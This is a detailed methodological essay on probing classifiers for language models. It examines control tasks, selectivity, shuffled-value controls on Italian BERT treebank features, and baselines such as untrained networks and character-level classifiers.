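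Selectivity is much lower for dependencies, at 6.6 for the default bilinear probe. (The paper's running text gives 16.7, which is the figure for the same probe with dropout.) The one-layer MLP scores higher on the random rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%), so its three-point lead over the bilinear probe may come from the MLP's own computation. When Hewitt and Liang applied weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the one-layer MLP's real accuracy fell to 90.5%, slightly below the tuned bilinear probe's 91.0%. Only the tuned two-layer MLP stayed ahead, by 1.8 points, and its selectivity was 3.0. The evidence for tree information that a bilinear probe can't extract is therefore weaker than the default accuracies suggest.

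### Which restrictions reduce memorization

Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. During training, it sets a random portion of the numbers in the input and hidden layers to zero (40% in the table). It lowered the tagging MLPs' selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. It worked well for the simple probes, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. The setting that Hewitt and Liang chose by hand for this probe gave a selectivity of only 7.9, and its real accuracy differed from dropout's by less than a point.

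Shrinking the hidden layers was more effective for the tagging MLPs. Cutting the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, but its real accuracy by only 0.1 points. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so this change cuts the probe from about a million weights to about 11,000. The number of weights is a poor measure of how much a probe can memorize, since the default linear probe has about 46,000 weights yet memorized fewer words than the small MLP.

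Using fewer training sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, since a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to learn an arbitrary label for every word. For dependencies, the same restriction lowered accuracy on the real task too much. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary, but no single restriction worked for both tasks across a broad range of settings.

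### ELMo's two layers change places

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The one-layer MLP showed the same reversal, with selectivities of 4.5 on the first layer and 8.8 on the second. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the starting word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to recognize words and use their identity as a clue to the tag.

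The reversal is less clear for dependencies. With the MLP, selectivity was −1.0 on the first layer and 1.4 on the second. With the bilinear probe, it was 6.7 and 6.2, and the first layer also had higher accuracy. But a difference of half a point is too small to interpret, because the two results Hewitt and Liang report for the default bilinear probe on the first layer differ by 0.7 points in accuracy.

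They used selectivity in the same way to compare ELMo with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's starting vectors. A linear probe tagged words almost as accurately from the untrained network (96.3%) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer. They concluded that probes on the second layer can't rely on word identity as much, and must get their accuracy from something ELMo has learned.

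### What the subtraction leaves open

That conclusion depends on what the probe trained on real tags learned, and selectivity is only indirect evidence of this because the two accuracies come from separately trained probes. The control accuracy shows how well a probe of this design can memorize words, but the other probe may have learned something else. A control accuracy of 71.2% therefore does not mean that 71.2 of the 97.2 points come from memorization.

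A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on word-level clues. If a network gave each word a vector containing only its usual part of speech, a probe would tag most words correctly from these vectors. It would do little better than guessing on the control task, because all nouns would have the same vector and the probe could not tell them apart. Selectivity would be very high, even though the vectors contained no information about the rest of the sentence. A control task can therefore detect that a probe has memorized individual words, but not that it relies on clues many words share.

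Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of the task. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context, so a lookup table can solve the task. They also question whether memorization should count against a probe, since learning words is part of learning a language. Choosing the most selective probe favours one that is bad at remembering words, whereas Pimentel and colleagues want the most accurate one.

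The two sides also disagree about what the probes' mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part-of-speech tags and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combines separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun into a category of its own. If so, the more powerful probe represents the vectors less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that the simpler probe is more likely to mislead, because the MLP makes fewer mistakes overall.

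The objection is strongest when researchers use selectivity to choose a probe and want to know only whether the information is present. In that case, a probe's ability to memorize is no reason to reject it. The control is still a useful warning about interpreting scores. An MLP that can learn random tags with 92.8% accuracy could reach a high score on real tags in several ways, and researchers can't tell from the score alone which one it used.

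### A prompt-based probe and a reset model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem while testing a probe with no separate classifier. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and had it predict a symbol for the tag. They froze the model's weights and trained only a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text to steer the model towards the task. They compared this method with an MLP and logistic regression, both on GPT-2's vectors, then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights.

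| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, control | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the trained model, prompting had the highest accuracy on real tags but also reached 74.48% on random ones, so it was the least selective of the three methods. On the reset copy, it scored 13.14% on real tags, barely more than the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP scored 47.89%. By this test, prompting learned the least on its own, so it ranks first here despite ranking last on selectivity.

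Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that random labels have nothing to do with the representation and so all of the control accuracy comes from the probe. Resetting the model sharply lowered control accuracy for all three methods, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP, but it should have made no difference under that assumption. Although the labels are random, a probe must still recognize each word before it can recall the label, and some vectors make that easier than others.

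Hewitt and Liang's own results show the same dependence. The linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, and their comparison of layers relies on this difference. But control accuracy was higher on their untrained network, at about 75.7%, probably because the network kept ELMo's trained starting vectors, which made word identity easy to read. Li and colleagues reset the parameters of the whole model, which probably made word identity hard to read.

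Selectivity therefore can't rank probes on a scale that holds for every model. The probes in the table also used different layers of GPT-2. The MLP used a learned mixture of all the layers and logistic regression used only the last, so part of the difference between 24.43 and 40.81 may come from the difference in layers.

The result on the reset copy doesn't show that prompting is a better probe, however. A prompt works through the model's own layers, so resetting the model disables the probe along with the representation, whereas an MLP sits outside the model and can still learn as much as before. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, that noise in the reset model hinders the prefix from learning. The score of 74.48% shows that a trained prefix on a working model can learn tens of thousands of arbitrary facts about words, or at least enough of them to label three quarters of the test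 tokens.

### Random labels as a routine check

Control tasks have become a common check on probes built for other purposes. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used an MLP probe to study whether RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, represents related parts of speech in overlapping ways. The probe scored 96% on 17 real tags and 63% on random ones. They considered this selectivity of 33 points acceptable because it was in line with earlier probes.

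This result equals the best tagging result in Hewitt and Liang's table, but the match means little because the model, the treebank and the number of tags all differ. Starace and colleagues also stopped training the control probe after as many updates as the real probe had needed. Random labels may take longer to learn, in which case this choice would raise selectivity. However, Hewitt and Liang found that stopping early had little effect on tagging in the range they tried. Starace and colleagues report a control for tagging but not for their second probe, which labels the grammatical relation between two words.

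In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) use probes to predict aspects of word meaning, such as whether a noun is animate or how concrete it is, from the vectors of Llama models. They added controls with randomly sampled labels at a reviewer's request.

### Parts of speech in sparse autoencoders

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied the control to a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognizable feature. Theirs turns the 4,096 numbers of a Llama 3 8B vector into 131,072. They trained linear probes on these features to predict 17 parts of speech.

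The probe reached an accuracy of 0.88 on real tags and 0.54 on random tags. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights all tags equally, was 0.78 on real tags and 0.42 on random tags. Bondielli and colleagues conclude from these gaps of 34 and 36 points that lexical identity plays a minor role.

Their baselines suggest a narrower conclusion. A probe on the model's context-free starting vectors also scored 0.88 and 0.78, compared with 0.92 and 0.84 on the original vectors from layer 30. Most of the tagging accuracy can therefore come from the word alone. The control makes it unlikely that the probe merely stores a tag for each word, but the features could still reflect each word's usual part of speech, as in the imaginary network above.

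Bondielli and colleagues make a similar point about small word classes. They found that a handful of features covers most determiners or conjunctions, while larger and more varied classes tend to need more. They caution that these few features may not reflect an abstract category, since features that respond to particular word forms can cover a class that has only a few. An average over all 17 tags can hide such cases.

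### From labels to numbers

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) extended control tasks to numerical properties in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They probed two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters) at 19 points during training. For the seven of their twelve tasks that have labels, they followed Hewitt and Liang. In the other five, a linear probe predicts a statistic, such as the logarithm of a word's frequency or of its probability given the previous word. The control for these assigns each word, word pair or word triple a value drawn at random from the real values.

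The score for these five tasks is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. At the end of training, the best layer of the larger model scored 0.886 for word frequency but only 0.179 for the extra information that a word two places back adds to the prediction of the current word.

In the numerical tasks, no word, pair or triple occurs in both training and testing, so s is zero and memorization doesn't help. A control probe's expected R² is about 0 at best, and it falls below 0 if the probe has fitted noise in the training data. If the real probe has an R² of 0.85 and the control probe −0.25, selectivity is 1.10. Wang and colleagues report selectivities above 1 for some of these tasks. Such values reflect how badly the control probe overfits more than they reflect the model, and the real probe's R² is easier to interpret.

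In the tasks with labels, training and test sentences share words, so the control probe can do well. Selectivity stayed negative in both models for dependency length and a word's depth in the tree, probably because the same word occurs at many depths while its control label never changes. The vectors may still encode depth when selectivity is negative. For example, a probe that is right 45% of the time on twelve depths may be well above chance, but its selectivity is −15 points if the control probe scores 60%.

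Wang and colleagues also applied the control to a measure other than accuracy, which is how strongly the model's training loss responds to changes in the directions that a probe reads. When they trained part-of-speech probes on between a quarter and a sixty-fourth of the data, the peak of this measure rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its full-data value. After they subtracted the same measure for a control probe, the peak stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its full-data value, so the subtraction removed most of the effect of a poorly fitted probe. It also added noise, because the measure varied about eight times as much between control probes as between real ones, so they averaged three control probes for each subtraction.

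### A study that rejected the control

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) decided against control tasks in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of letter counting in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They asked the models questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three counts, but linear probes on the last token of the word recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. On individual tokens, probes for Qwen 2.5 3B exceeded 90% in the early layers.

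Datta and colleagues argue that a control task would have nothing to detect, because no word in the test set occurs in training. For single tokens, they likewise kept the training and test tokens separate. The formula for the ceiling supports their argument. With no shared words, s is zero, so control accuracy can't exceed that of the best guess, and selectivity is just how far the probe beats guessing.

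They go further and conclude that their results reflect only what the vectors contain, not superficial memorization. This is convincing for single tokens but less so for whole words, because two different words can share a token. A probe might memorize that the ending "ness" contains two s's and use this for a word outside its training data. Giving each whole word a random label would not detect this. A better control would give each token a random count and label each word with the sum of its tokens' counts. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detected only length could beat chance on new words, though it probably wouldn't reach 80%.

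## Altering the labels of a treebank: the Italian BERT experiments

Control tasks work for probes that label single words, because a word type can keep the same random label in training and test. Many probing tasks instead give one value to a whole sentence, such as the depth of its tree, and sentences rarely recur. For these tasks, Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Tasks Under Pressure*, kept the sentences and altered the values, either by shuffling the real values among sentences or by replacing them with random numbers. If a probe did much better on the gold values than on the altered ones, they would take this as a sign that the vectors encode the property. They present the method as a successor to control tasks and to the constant-property training sets of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), in which a property never varies and so can't help the language model.

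### 77 features of 21,991 sentences

The sentences come from the Italian Universal Dependencies Treebank, which has 35,480 sentences of 1 to 308 tokens. Miaschi and colleagues kept those within ten tokens of the median length of 20. This left 21,991 sentences, or about 1,000 for each length from 10 to 30 tokens. They took 77 features, in seven groups, from each sentence's annotation.

| Group | Examples of features |
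| --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | Share of the words that are nouns, determiners or punctuation |
| Verb inflection | Share of the verbs in each tense, mood, person and number |
| Verb structure | Number of verbs that head a clause, average number of dependents per verb |
| Tree structure | Depth of the tree, average and longest dependency link, clause length |
| Word order | Share of subjects and objects before or after the verb |
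| Syntactic relations | Share of the words in each dependency relation |
| Subordination | Share of subordinate clauses, length of chains of them |

A dependency link's length is the distance between a word and the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", "keys" is four positions from "are" and "cabinet" is two from "to", while the other four links join adjacent words. The average link length is therefore 10/6, or about 1.67.

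The language model was an Italian BERT trained on Wikipedia and OPUS, a large collection of translated texts. To represent a sentence, Miaschi and colleagues used the vector of the marker that BERT places before the first word. Their probe was a linear support vector regressor. Like other linear probes, it computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and training minimizes the total of

max(0, |true value − predicted value| − ε)

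together with a penalty on large weights. Errors smaller than ε cost nothing, and larger ones cost in proportion to their size. The score for each feature is the Spearman correlation between the predicted values and those in the dataset, averaged over BERT's 12 layers.

### Six altered-value datasets

In the swapped datasets, each sentence receives another sentence's value. For example, a sentence with an average link length of 2.86 might get 8.83. In the random datasets, each sentence gets a random number between the lowest and highest values observed, which are 1.33 and 9.78 for average link length.

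Many of the features depend on sentence length, so Miaschi and colleagues made three versions of each dataset. The first alters values among sentences of any length, the second only among sentences in the same length range (10–15, 15–20, 20–25 or 25–30 tokens), and the third only among sentences of exactly the same length.

The researchers expected the swapped values to be the hardest test because they are realistic. In a two-dimensional plot of the datasets, the swapped values completely overlapped the gold ones, while the random values lay further away. But a link length of 8.83 taken from another sentence is no easier to predict from the sentence it is assigned to just because it is plausible.

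### A gap of "almost 1.0"

The probe's correlation with the gold values averaged 0.66. Miaschi and colleagues report a gap of "almost 1.0" between the gold and altered scores, and a gap of about 0.80 even when they swapped values among sentences of similar or equal length. They call this gap an error reduction rate and describe it as the difference between the two scores, but give no formula.

It can't be a plain difference. With a gold score of 0.66, a difference of 1.0 would require a correlation of −0.34 on the altered values, and a difference of 0.80 would require −0.14. A probe has no reason to get shuffled values systematically backwards. The usual definition of error reduction doesn't fit either. It treats 1 minus the score as the error, so if the altered score is 0, the error falls from 1 to 0.34, a reduction of only 0.66. The reported figures do fit

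gap = (gold score − altered score) / gold score

With this formula, an altered score of 0 gives a gap of 1.0, and a gap of 0.80 means an altered score of about 0.13. The 0.13 is approximate because the reported gap may be an average of gaps calculated for separate features or groups.

Dividing by the gold score makes the largest gaps uninformative. If the altered score is 0, the gap is 1.0 whether the gold score is 0.66 or 0.05.

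### Why no probe can predict shuffled values

Miaschi and colleagues infer from the gap that the model can recognize altered values, and that the probe is probably relying on implicit linguistic knowledge to predict the gold ones. However, an unrestricted shuffle would produce the same gap for almost any representation. The shuffle assigns values to sentences at random, so nothing in a sentence can help predict its value. The expected correlation on held-out sentences is therefore zero, whether the vectors come from BERT, come from an untrained network, or contain only the number of tokens.

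Suppose a probe receives only sentence length and its predictions correlate at 0.70 with true tree depth. When the experimenter shuffles the depths, the correlation drops to about 0 and the gap is 1.0. This matches the result for BERT, although the probe has no information about syntax.

The shuffle tests whether a score could have arisen by chance or from a fault in the experiment, such as test values leaking into training. Chance was already unlikely, because with 2,000 test sentences, correlations with shuffled values would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, far below 0.66.

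Miaschi and colleagues do not say how they divided the sentences between training and testing, but the low scores also suggest that they scored the probe on sentences it had not seen. An ordinary linear regression with 768 inputs and 21,991 sentences, scored on its own training data, would reach a correlation of about √(768/21,991), or 0.19, with pure noise. The gap would then be about 0.72, rather than almost 1.0.

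In a control task, a word keeps its random label from training to test, so a probe can score well by memorizing it. This let Hewitt and Liang show that their MLP memorized more than their linear probe. With shuffled sentence values, both probes would score about zero, because a value memorized for one sentence doesn't apply to any other. A low score on shuffled values therefore isn't evidence that a probe is bad at memorizing.

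### How length survives a swap

Swapping values only among sentences of equal length makes the control more informative, because sentence length remains a cue to the value. The invented example below has nine sentences, three of each length. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, but the depths overlap.

| Length in tokens | True depths | Depths after the swap | Prediction from length alone |
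| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 20 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 4 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 30 | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |

After the swap, every sentence has the wrong depth. A probe that predicts the average depth for each length still has a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the swapped depths, the same as with the true ones. The swap only moves depths between sentences of the same length, and the probe makes the same prediction for all of them.

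Suppose that the vectors also encode depth exactly. A probe trained on the true depths can score 1.0. When the experimenter trains a new probe on many sentences with swapped depths, information about true depth does not help, and the best prediction is again the average depth for each length. The score drops to 0.70, a gap of 0.30, while the probe that used only length has a gap of 0. This version of the control can therefore separate the two cases, whereas an unrestricted shuffle gives both a gap of 1.0.

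Miaschi and colleagues say their regressor was trained to predict both authentic and altered values, which suggests they trained a new probe for each dataset. If so, the score of about 0.13 on the length-restricted swaps is a rough estimate of how well length alone predicts an average feature. This is far below the average gold score of 0.66, so length probably explains only a small part of the gold score. This comparison is better evidence for their position than the gap of almost 1.0.

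Results differed widely between features, however. The gap was smallest for tree structure, and results for subordination were similar. Miaschi and colleagues note that these features are the most sensitive to sentence length, which BERT encodes very accurately, and suggest that the probe may be using length to predict them. For the other groups, scores on the altered values were very low.

The correlation between sentence length and tree depth can be much stronger than in the example. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.848 in a corpus of medieval Latin documents with short, formulaic sentences, where length accounts for 72% of the variation in depth. This was the strongest correlation among six Latin corpora, and it was generally weaker where sentences were longer.

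### Which features rank highest

Miaschi and colleagues also ranked the 77 features by how well the probe predicted them and compared the ranking for each altered dataset with the gold ranking.

| Altered dataset | Correlation with the gold ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Random, unrestricted | 0.08 |
| Random, within length ranges | 0.46 |
| Random, within exact lengths | 0.33 |
| Swapped, unrestricted | −0.15 |
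| Swapped, within length ranges | 0.05 |
| Swapped, within exact lengths | 0.06 |

Only 0.46 and 0.33 are statistically significant. The results for the two unrestricted datasets provide little information about BERT, since every feature in them has an expected score of zero, so the ranking is noise. The swaps within exact lengths are more informative. Their ranking mainly reflects how closely each feature follows length and is almost unrelated to the gold ranking, so the features that the probe predicts best from BERT's vectors are mostly not the ones that depend most on length.

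The correlations of 0.46 and 0.33 may come from how Miaschi and colleagues generated the random values. Suppose clitic pronouns, such as the "lo" in "lo vedo" ("I see it"), make up 5% of words on average at every sentence length. The highest share in any one sentence might still be 30% among 10-token sentences and 12% among 30-token ones, because a few pronouns make up a larger part of a short sentence. Random values between 0 and these maximums would average 15% and 6%. They would then depend on length even though the real averages don't, so a probe could predict them. This would mostly affect features that measure shares of words, which make up most of the top of the gold ranking.

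Miaschi and colleagues list the top 15 features for the gold dataset and two altered datasets, and the share of words that are the root of the tree ranks first in all three. They explain that this feature is a proxy for length, and it is almost a restatement of length. Every sentence has exactly one root, so the share is 1/10 in a ten-word sentence and 1/20 in a twenty-word one. Swapping this value between sentences of equal length changes nothing, so a dataset altered that way still contains the gold values for this feature.

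Two other features, the share of sentence-final punctuation and the number of verbs that head a clause, appear in all three top-15 lists. Most sentences end in a single full stop, so its share also falls as sentences get longer. The other top features in the swapped dataset include tree depth, the longest dependency link and several measures of subordination. None of these is in the gold top 15, which instead includes the shares of prepositions, determiners, proper nouns and punctuation.

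Some of the top-ranked gold features are nearly duplicates. For example, punctuation appears both as a part of speech and as a dependency relation. The 77 features therefore amount to fewer than 77 independent tests, and the best scores reflect which kinds of words a sentence contains more than how those words fit together.

In their abstract, Miaschi and colleagues say their results suggest that probing tasks can serve as "reliable diagnostic methods". Their conclusion is more qualified, saying that performance on the gold values suggests the probe relies on linguistic competence, but that it tends to learn surface patterns when the altered values respect sentence length. The experiment supports the claim about surface patterns better than the claim about linguistic competence, because length is the only cue they isolated. Swapping values between sentences of the same length also breaks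 the connection between a sentence's value and its commas, conjunctions or verbs. A probe that counted these would do well on the gold values and badly on the swapped ones, just as a probe that detected syntax would.

### Short sentences, long sentences and layers

Limiting sentences to 10 to 30 tokens made them easier to compare but excluded more than a third of the treebank. In a preliminary test with gold values, Miaschi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47 for sentences under 10 tokens and 0.56 for those over 30, both below the 0.66 for the main group. The three groups differ in size and in how much sentence length varies within them, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that BERT represents the shorter and longer sentences less well.

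*Testing the Effectiveness of the Diagnostic Probing Paradigm on Italian Treebanks* (Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues, 2023) extended the experiments to the shortest and longest sentences. Probes again predicted gold values better than altered ones. The researchers stated the problem more directly this time, calling sentence length "a highly influential factor" that can confound the probe's predictions.

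The distribution of feature values changes with sentence length. The 2023 study reports the average value of each group of features and its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For subordination, the average rises from 16.73 in the shortest sentences to 48.67 in the longest, while the coefficient falls from 0.96 to 0.29. For tree structure, the average rises from 4.62 to 17.37 and the coefficient falls from 1.17 to 0.29. A short sentence often has no subordinate clause, and adding one can change several features at once, whereas one more clause makes less difference in a long sentence. The same probing task can therefore differ between short and long sentences.

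The average for parts of speech barely changes, from 3.56 to 3.68. This is not good evidence that these features are independent of length, because the shares of all the parts of speech in a sentence must add up to 100%.

In the 2021 study, the gold score fell by an average of only 0.0017 per layer, or about 0.02 from BERT's first layer to its last. Miaschi and colleagues suspected that the narrow range of lengths was responsible for this small change, since their earlier study on the whole treebank had found significant differences between layers.

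Both studies used only BERT. One referee of the 2023 study asked for another language model or another kind of probe, and for a comparison with a baseline. The other asked whether swapping might use some sentences' values several times and so produce too many middling values. The 2021 paper describes the method as a shuffle, which uses each value exactly once. Even drawing values with repetition would preserve their original proportions on average.

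### Scoring gold values within one length

A more direct test of whether a probe relies on length would keep the gold values and compare only sentences of equal length. The experimenter would train the probe on sentences of all lengths, calculate the Spearman correlation separately for test sentences of 10 tokens, 11 tokens and so on up to 30, and average the 21 results. A probe that uses only length gives every sentence in a group the same prediction, so it can't rank them. In the nine-sentence example, its correlation of 0.70 would disappear, while a probe that detected true depth would still score 1.0.

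The Italian dataset is large enough for this test. If a fifth of the sentences were held out for testing, each length would have about 200 test sentences. The standard error of a correlation near zero would then be about 0.07 for one length and 0.015 for the average over all 21 lengths. Training a separate probe for each length would work less well, because each probe would have only about 800 sentences to fit 768 weights.

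Even a good probe would usually score lower on this test than on the full dataset, because trees of equal-length sentences differ less in depth and are harder to rank. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that the whole difference came from a shortcut. A high score wouldn't prove that the probe detects syntax either, because two 20-word sentences can still differ in their number of verbs or conjunctions. Running the same test with a text-only classifier would show how well the trees can be ranked from those words alone.

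If there are too few sentences of each length, researchers can instead use a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of length from both the predicted and true values:

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between predicted and true depth, r₂ between predicted depth and length, and r₃ between true depth and length. Suppose a probe has an r₁ of 0.80 and an r₂ of 0.90 on a corpus where r₃ is 0.848, as in the Latin documents. The partial correlation between predicted and true depth, controlling for length, is 0.16, so most of the 0.80 could come from length.

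Another option is to give the probe the sentence length and measure how much the vectors improve its predictions. *Wave to Syntax* (2023) uses this design to predict tree depth from speech models. Its regressions use the models' vectors, the number of words, counts of each word, and combinations of these. If the vectors and the number of words together predict depth better than the number of words alone, the vectors must contain something useful besides length.

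When a property has two labels, researchers can balance them at each sentence length. *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (2022) does this for the English construction in "the more you practise, the better you get". The probe has to distinguish sentences with this construction from similar sentences without it, and both kinds are equally common at every length in the chosen range.

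*Linguistic Knowledge Can Enhance Encoder-Decoder Models (If You Let It)* (2024) uses another dataset of Italian and English sentences, each exactly 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 tokens long, with human ratings of their complexity. Grouping the sentences by length is meant to make tree depth and dependency links comparable within each group.

Miaschi had already used a length-only baseline and groups of equal length in a different experiment. *Tracking Linguistic Abilities in Neural Language Models* (Miaschi, 2022) describes regressors that use 78 linguistic features to predict a sentence's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts its words. Length alone gave a correlation of 0.38 with BERT's perplexity and 0.22 with GPT-2's, and the full set of features did better for both. Among 758 sentences of exactly 16 tokens, features less closely related to length became more important,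 especially parts of speech. These regressors took linguistic features as input, not BERT's vectors, but the same checks would work for a probe.

Breaking down a probe's errors by sentence length can also show where its predictions are too high or too low on average. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests probes that predict how many separate propositions a sentence contains. When the sentences were sorted by length and split into tenths, the average error in each of the nine shorter tenths was between −0.26 and +0.97. In the longest tenth, which had sentences of 48 to 98 tokens, three probes predicted too few propositions, by averages of 1.53, 1.89 and 2.27. A correlation within each length would miss an error like this, because subtracting two from every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged.

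## Comparing a probe with untrained networks and with plain text

A probe does no better than chance on shuffled labels whether or not its network is trained, so shuffling can't show what the training contributed. To find out, researchers keep the gold labels and change what the probe receives. They might train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, or train a simple classifier on the text itself, and compare the scores.

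### Five baselines

| Baseline | What it uses | What the comparison tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance, or always giving the most common label | Only the proportions of the labels | Whether the vectors help to predict the label at all |
| All weights random | Vectors from an untrained copy of the network | Whether training made the label easier to predict |
| Only the embeddings trained | Trained starting vectors passed through random layers | Whether the trained layers do better than random mixing |
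| Embedding layer | The trained starting vectors alone | Whether the later layers add anything to the word itself |
| Text-only classifier | Words or characters, without the network | Whether simple patterns in the text predict the label |

Belinkov notes that studies use different baselines, and that a probe can extract a significant amount of information even from random features. Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as a complement to random networks.

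*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) gives results for all five baselines on the same 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, a small MLP probe predicts one grammatical feature of a word in a sentence, such as the case of a noun, from a learned mixture of the model's layers. The probe trains on 2,000 sentences, and no target word occurs in both the training and test sets. The text-only classifier is a small recurrent network that reads the sentence one character at a time and learns only from those 2,000 sentences. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of two models trained on about 100 languages, and their lead over each baseline in percentage points.

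| Baseline | mBERT baseline | Lead of mBERT (90.4) | XLM-RoBERTa baseline | Lead of XLM-RoBERTa (91.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common label | 41.0 | 49.4 | 41.0 | 50.8 |
| All weights random | 67.0 | 23.4 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| Only the embeddings trained | 73.5 | 16.9 | 74.7 | 17.1 |
| Embedding layer | 80 | 10 | 82.2 | 9.6 |
| Character-level classifier | 85.0 | 5.4 | 85.0 | 6.8 |

mBERT's average lead is either 49 or 5 points, depending on the baseline. The lead also varies widely between tasks. On noun case, mBERT scored 88.8% and the character-level classifier 78.9%, but on verb gender they were almost level, at 88.0% and 87.8%.

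*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* rejects random networks as baselines because probes on them rely mostly on word identity. I don't find this a strong reason, since it is useful to know how accurate a probe can be using word identity alone. A better reason, shown in the table, is that the random networks are much easier to beat than the character-level classifier.

### Why an untrained network contains so much

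An untrained network gives each word a random vector. Two random vectors of 768 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) usually within about 0.07 of zero. Each word's vector therefore points in a distinct direction, so a probe can learn a label for each word.

In a recurrent network, random weights also preserve information about word order. Leaving out the steps that keep the numbers within bounds, the network's state after word t is

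h(t) = Wx(t) + Uh(t−1) = Wx(t) + UWx(t−1) + U²Wx(t−2) + …

where x(t) is the vector of word t, and W and U are fixed random matrices. Each earlier word has passed through U a different number of times. At "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", the nearer "the" contributes UWx and the first one U⁴Wx, so the same word leaves a different trace at each distance. Conneau and colleagues describe this as a form of positional encoding. Engineers have long exploited the effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network random and train only the classifier that reads its state.

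BERT encodes position more directly, by adding a separate vector for each position to the word's vector. Even a random position vector identifies its position. But attention with small random weights spreads almost evenly over the sentence, so it adds little more than an average of all the words to each word's vector. This fits the results for the random versions of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, where masking the words around the target or shuffling the sentence changed accuracy by less than one point.

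A probe can rely on word identity even when no target word occurs in both training and test, probably because both models split words into pieces and the probe nearly always reads the vector of the last piece. If a model splits "cabinets" into "cabinet" and "s", a probe can memorize that "s" usually means plural and apply this to a new noun.

### How the gap depends on the probe's training data

Zhang and Bowman's 2018 comparison of trained and untrained networks, which helped start the dispute over probing, shows how much the result depends on the number of labelled examples. Besides part-of-speech tags, they tested supertags from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The verb "helped", for example, can have the supertag (S\NP)/NP, which means it takes an object on its right and a subject on its left to form a sentence. There are 1,327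 supertags, and choosing the right one requires more context than choosing a part of speech.

The table compares MLP probes on an untrained recurrent network and on a language model trained on 63 million sentences, using the better of each network's two contextual layers. The lookup table gives every word its most common label in the training data. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

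| Task | Share of labelled data | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| CCG supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| CCG supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| CCG supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

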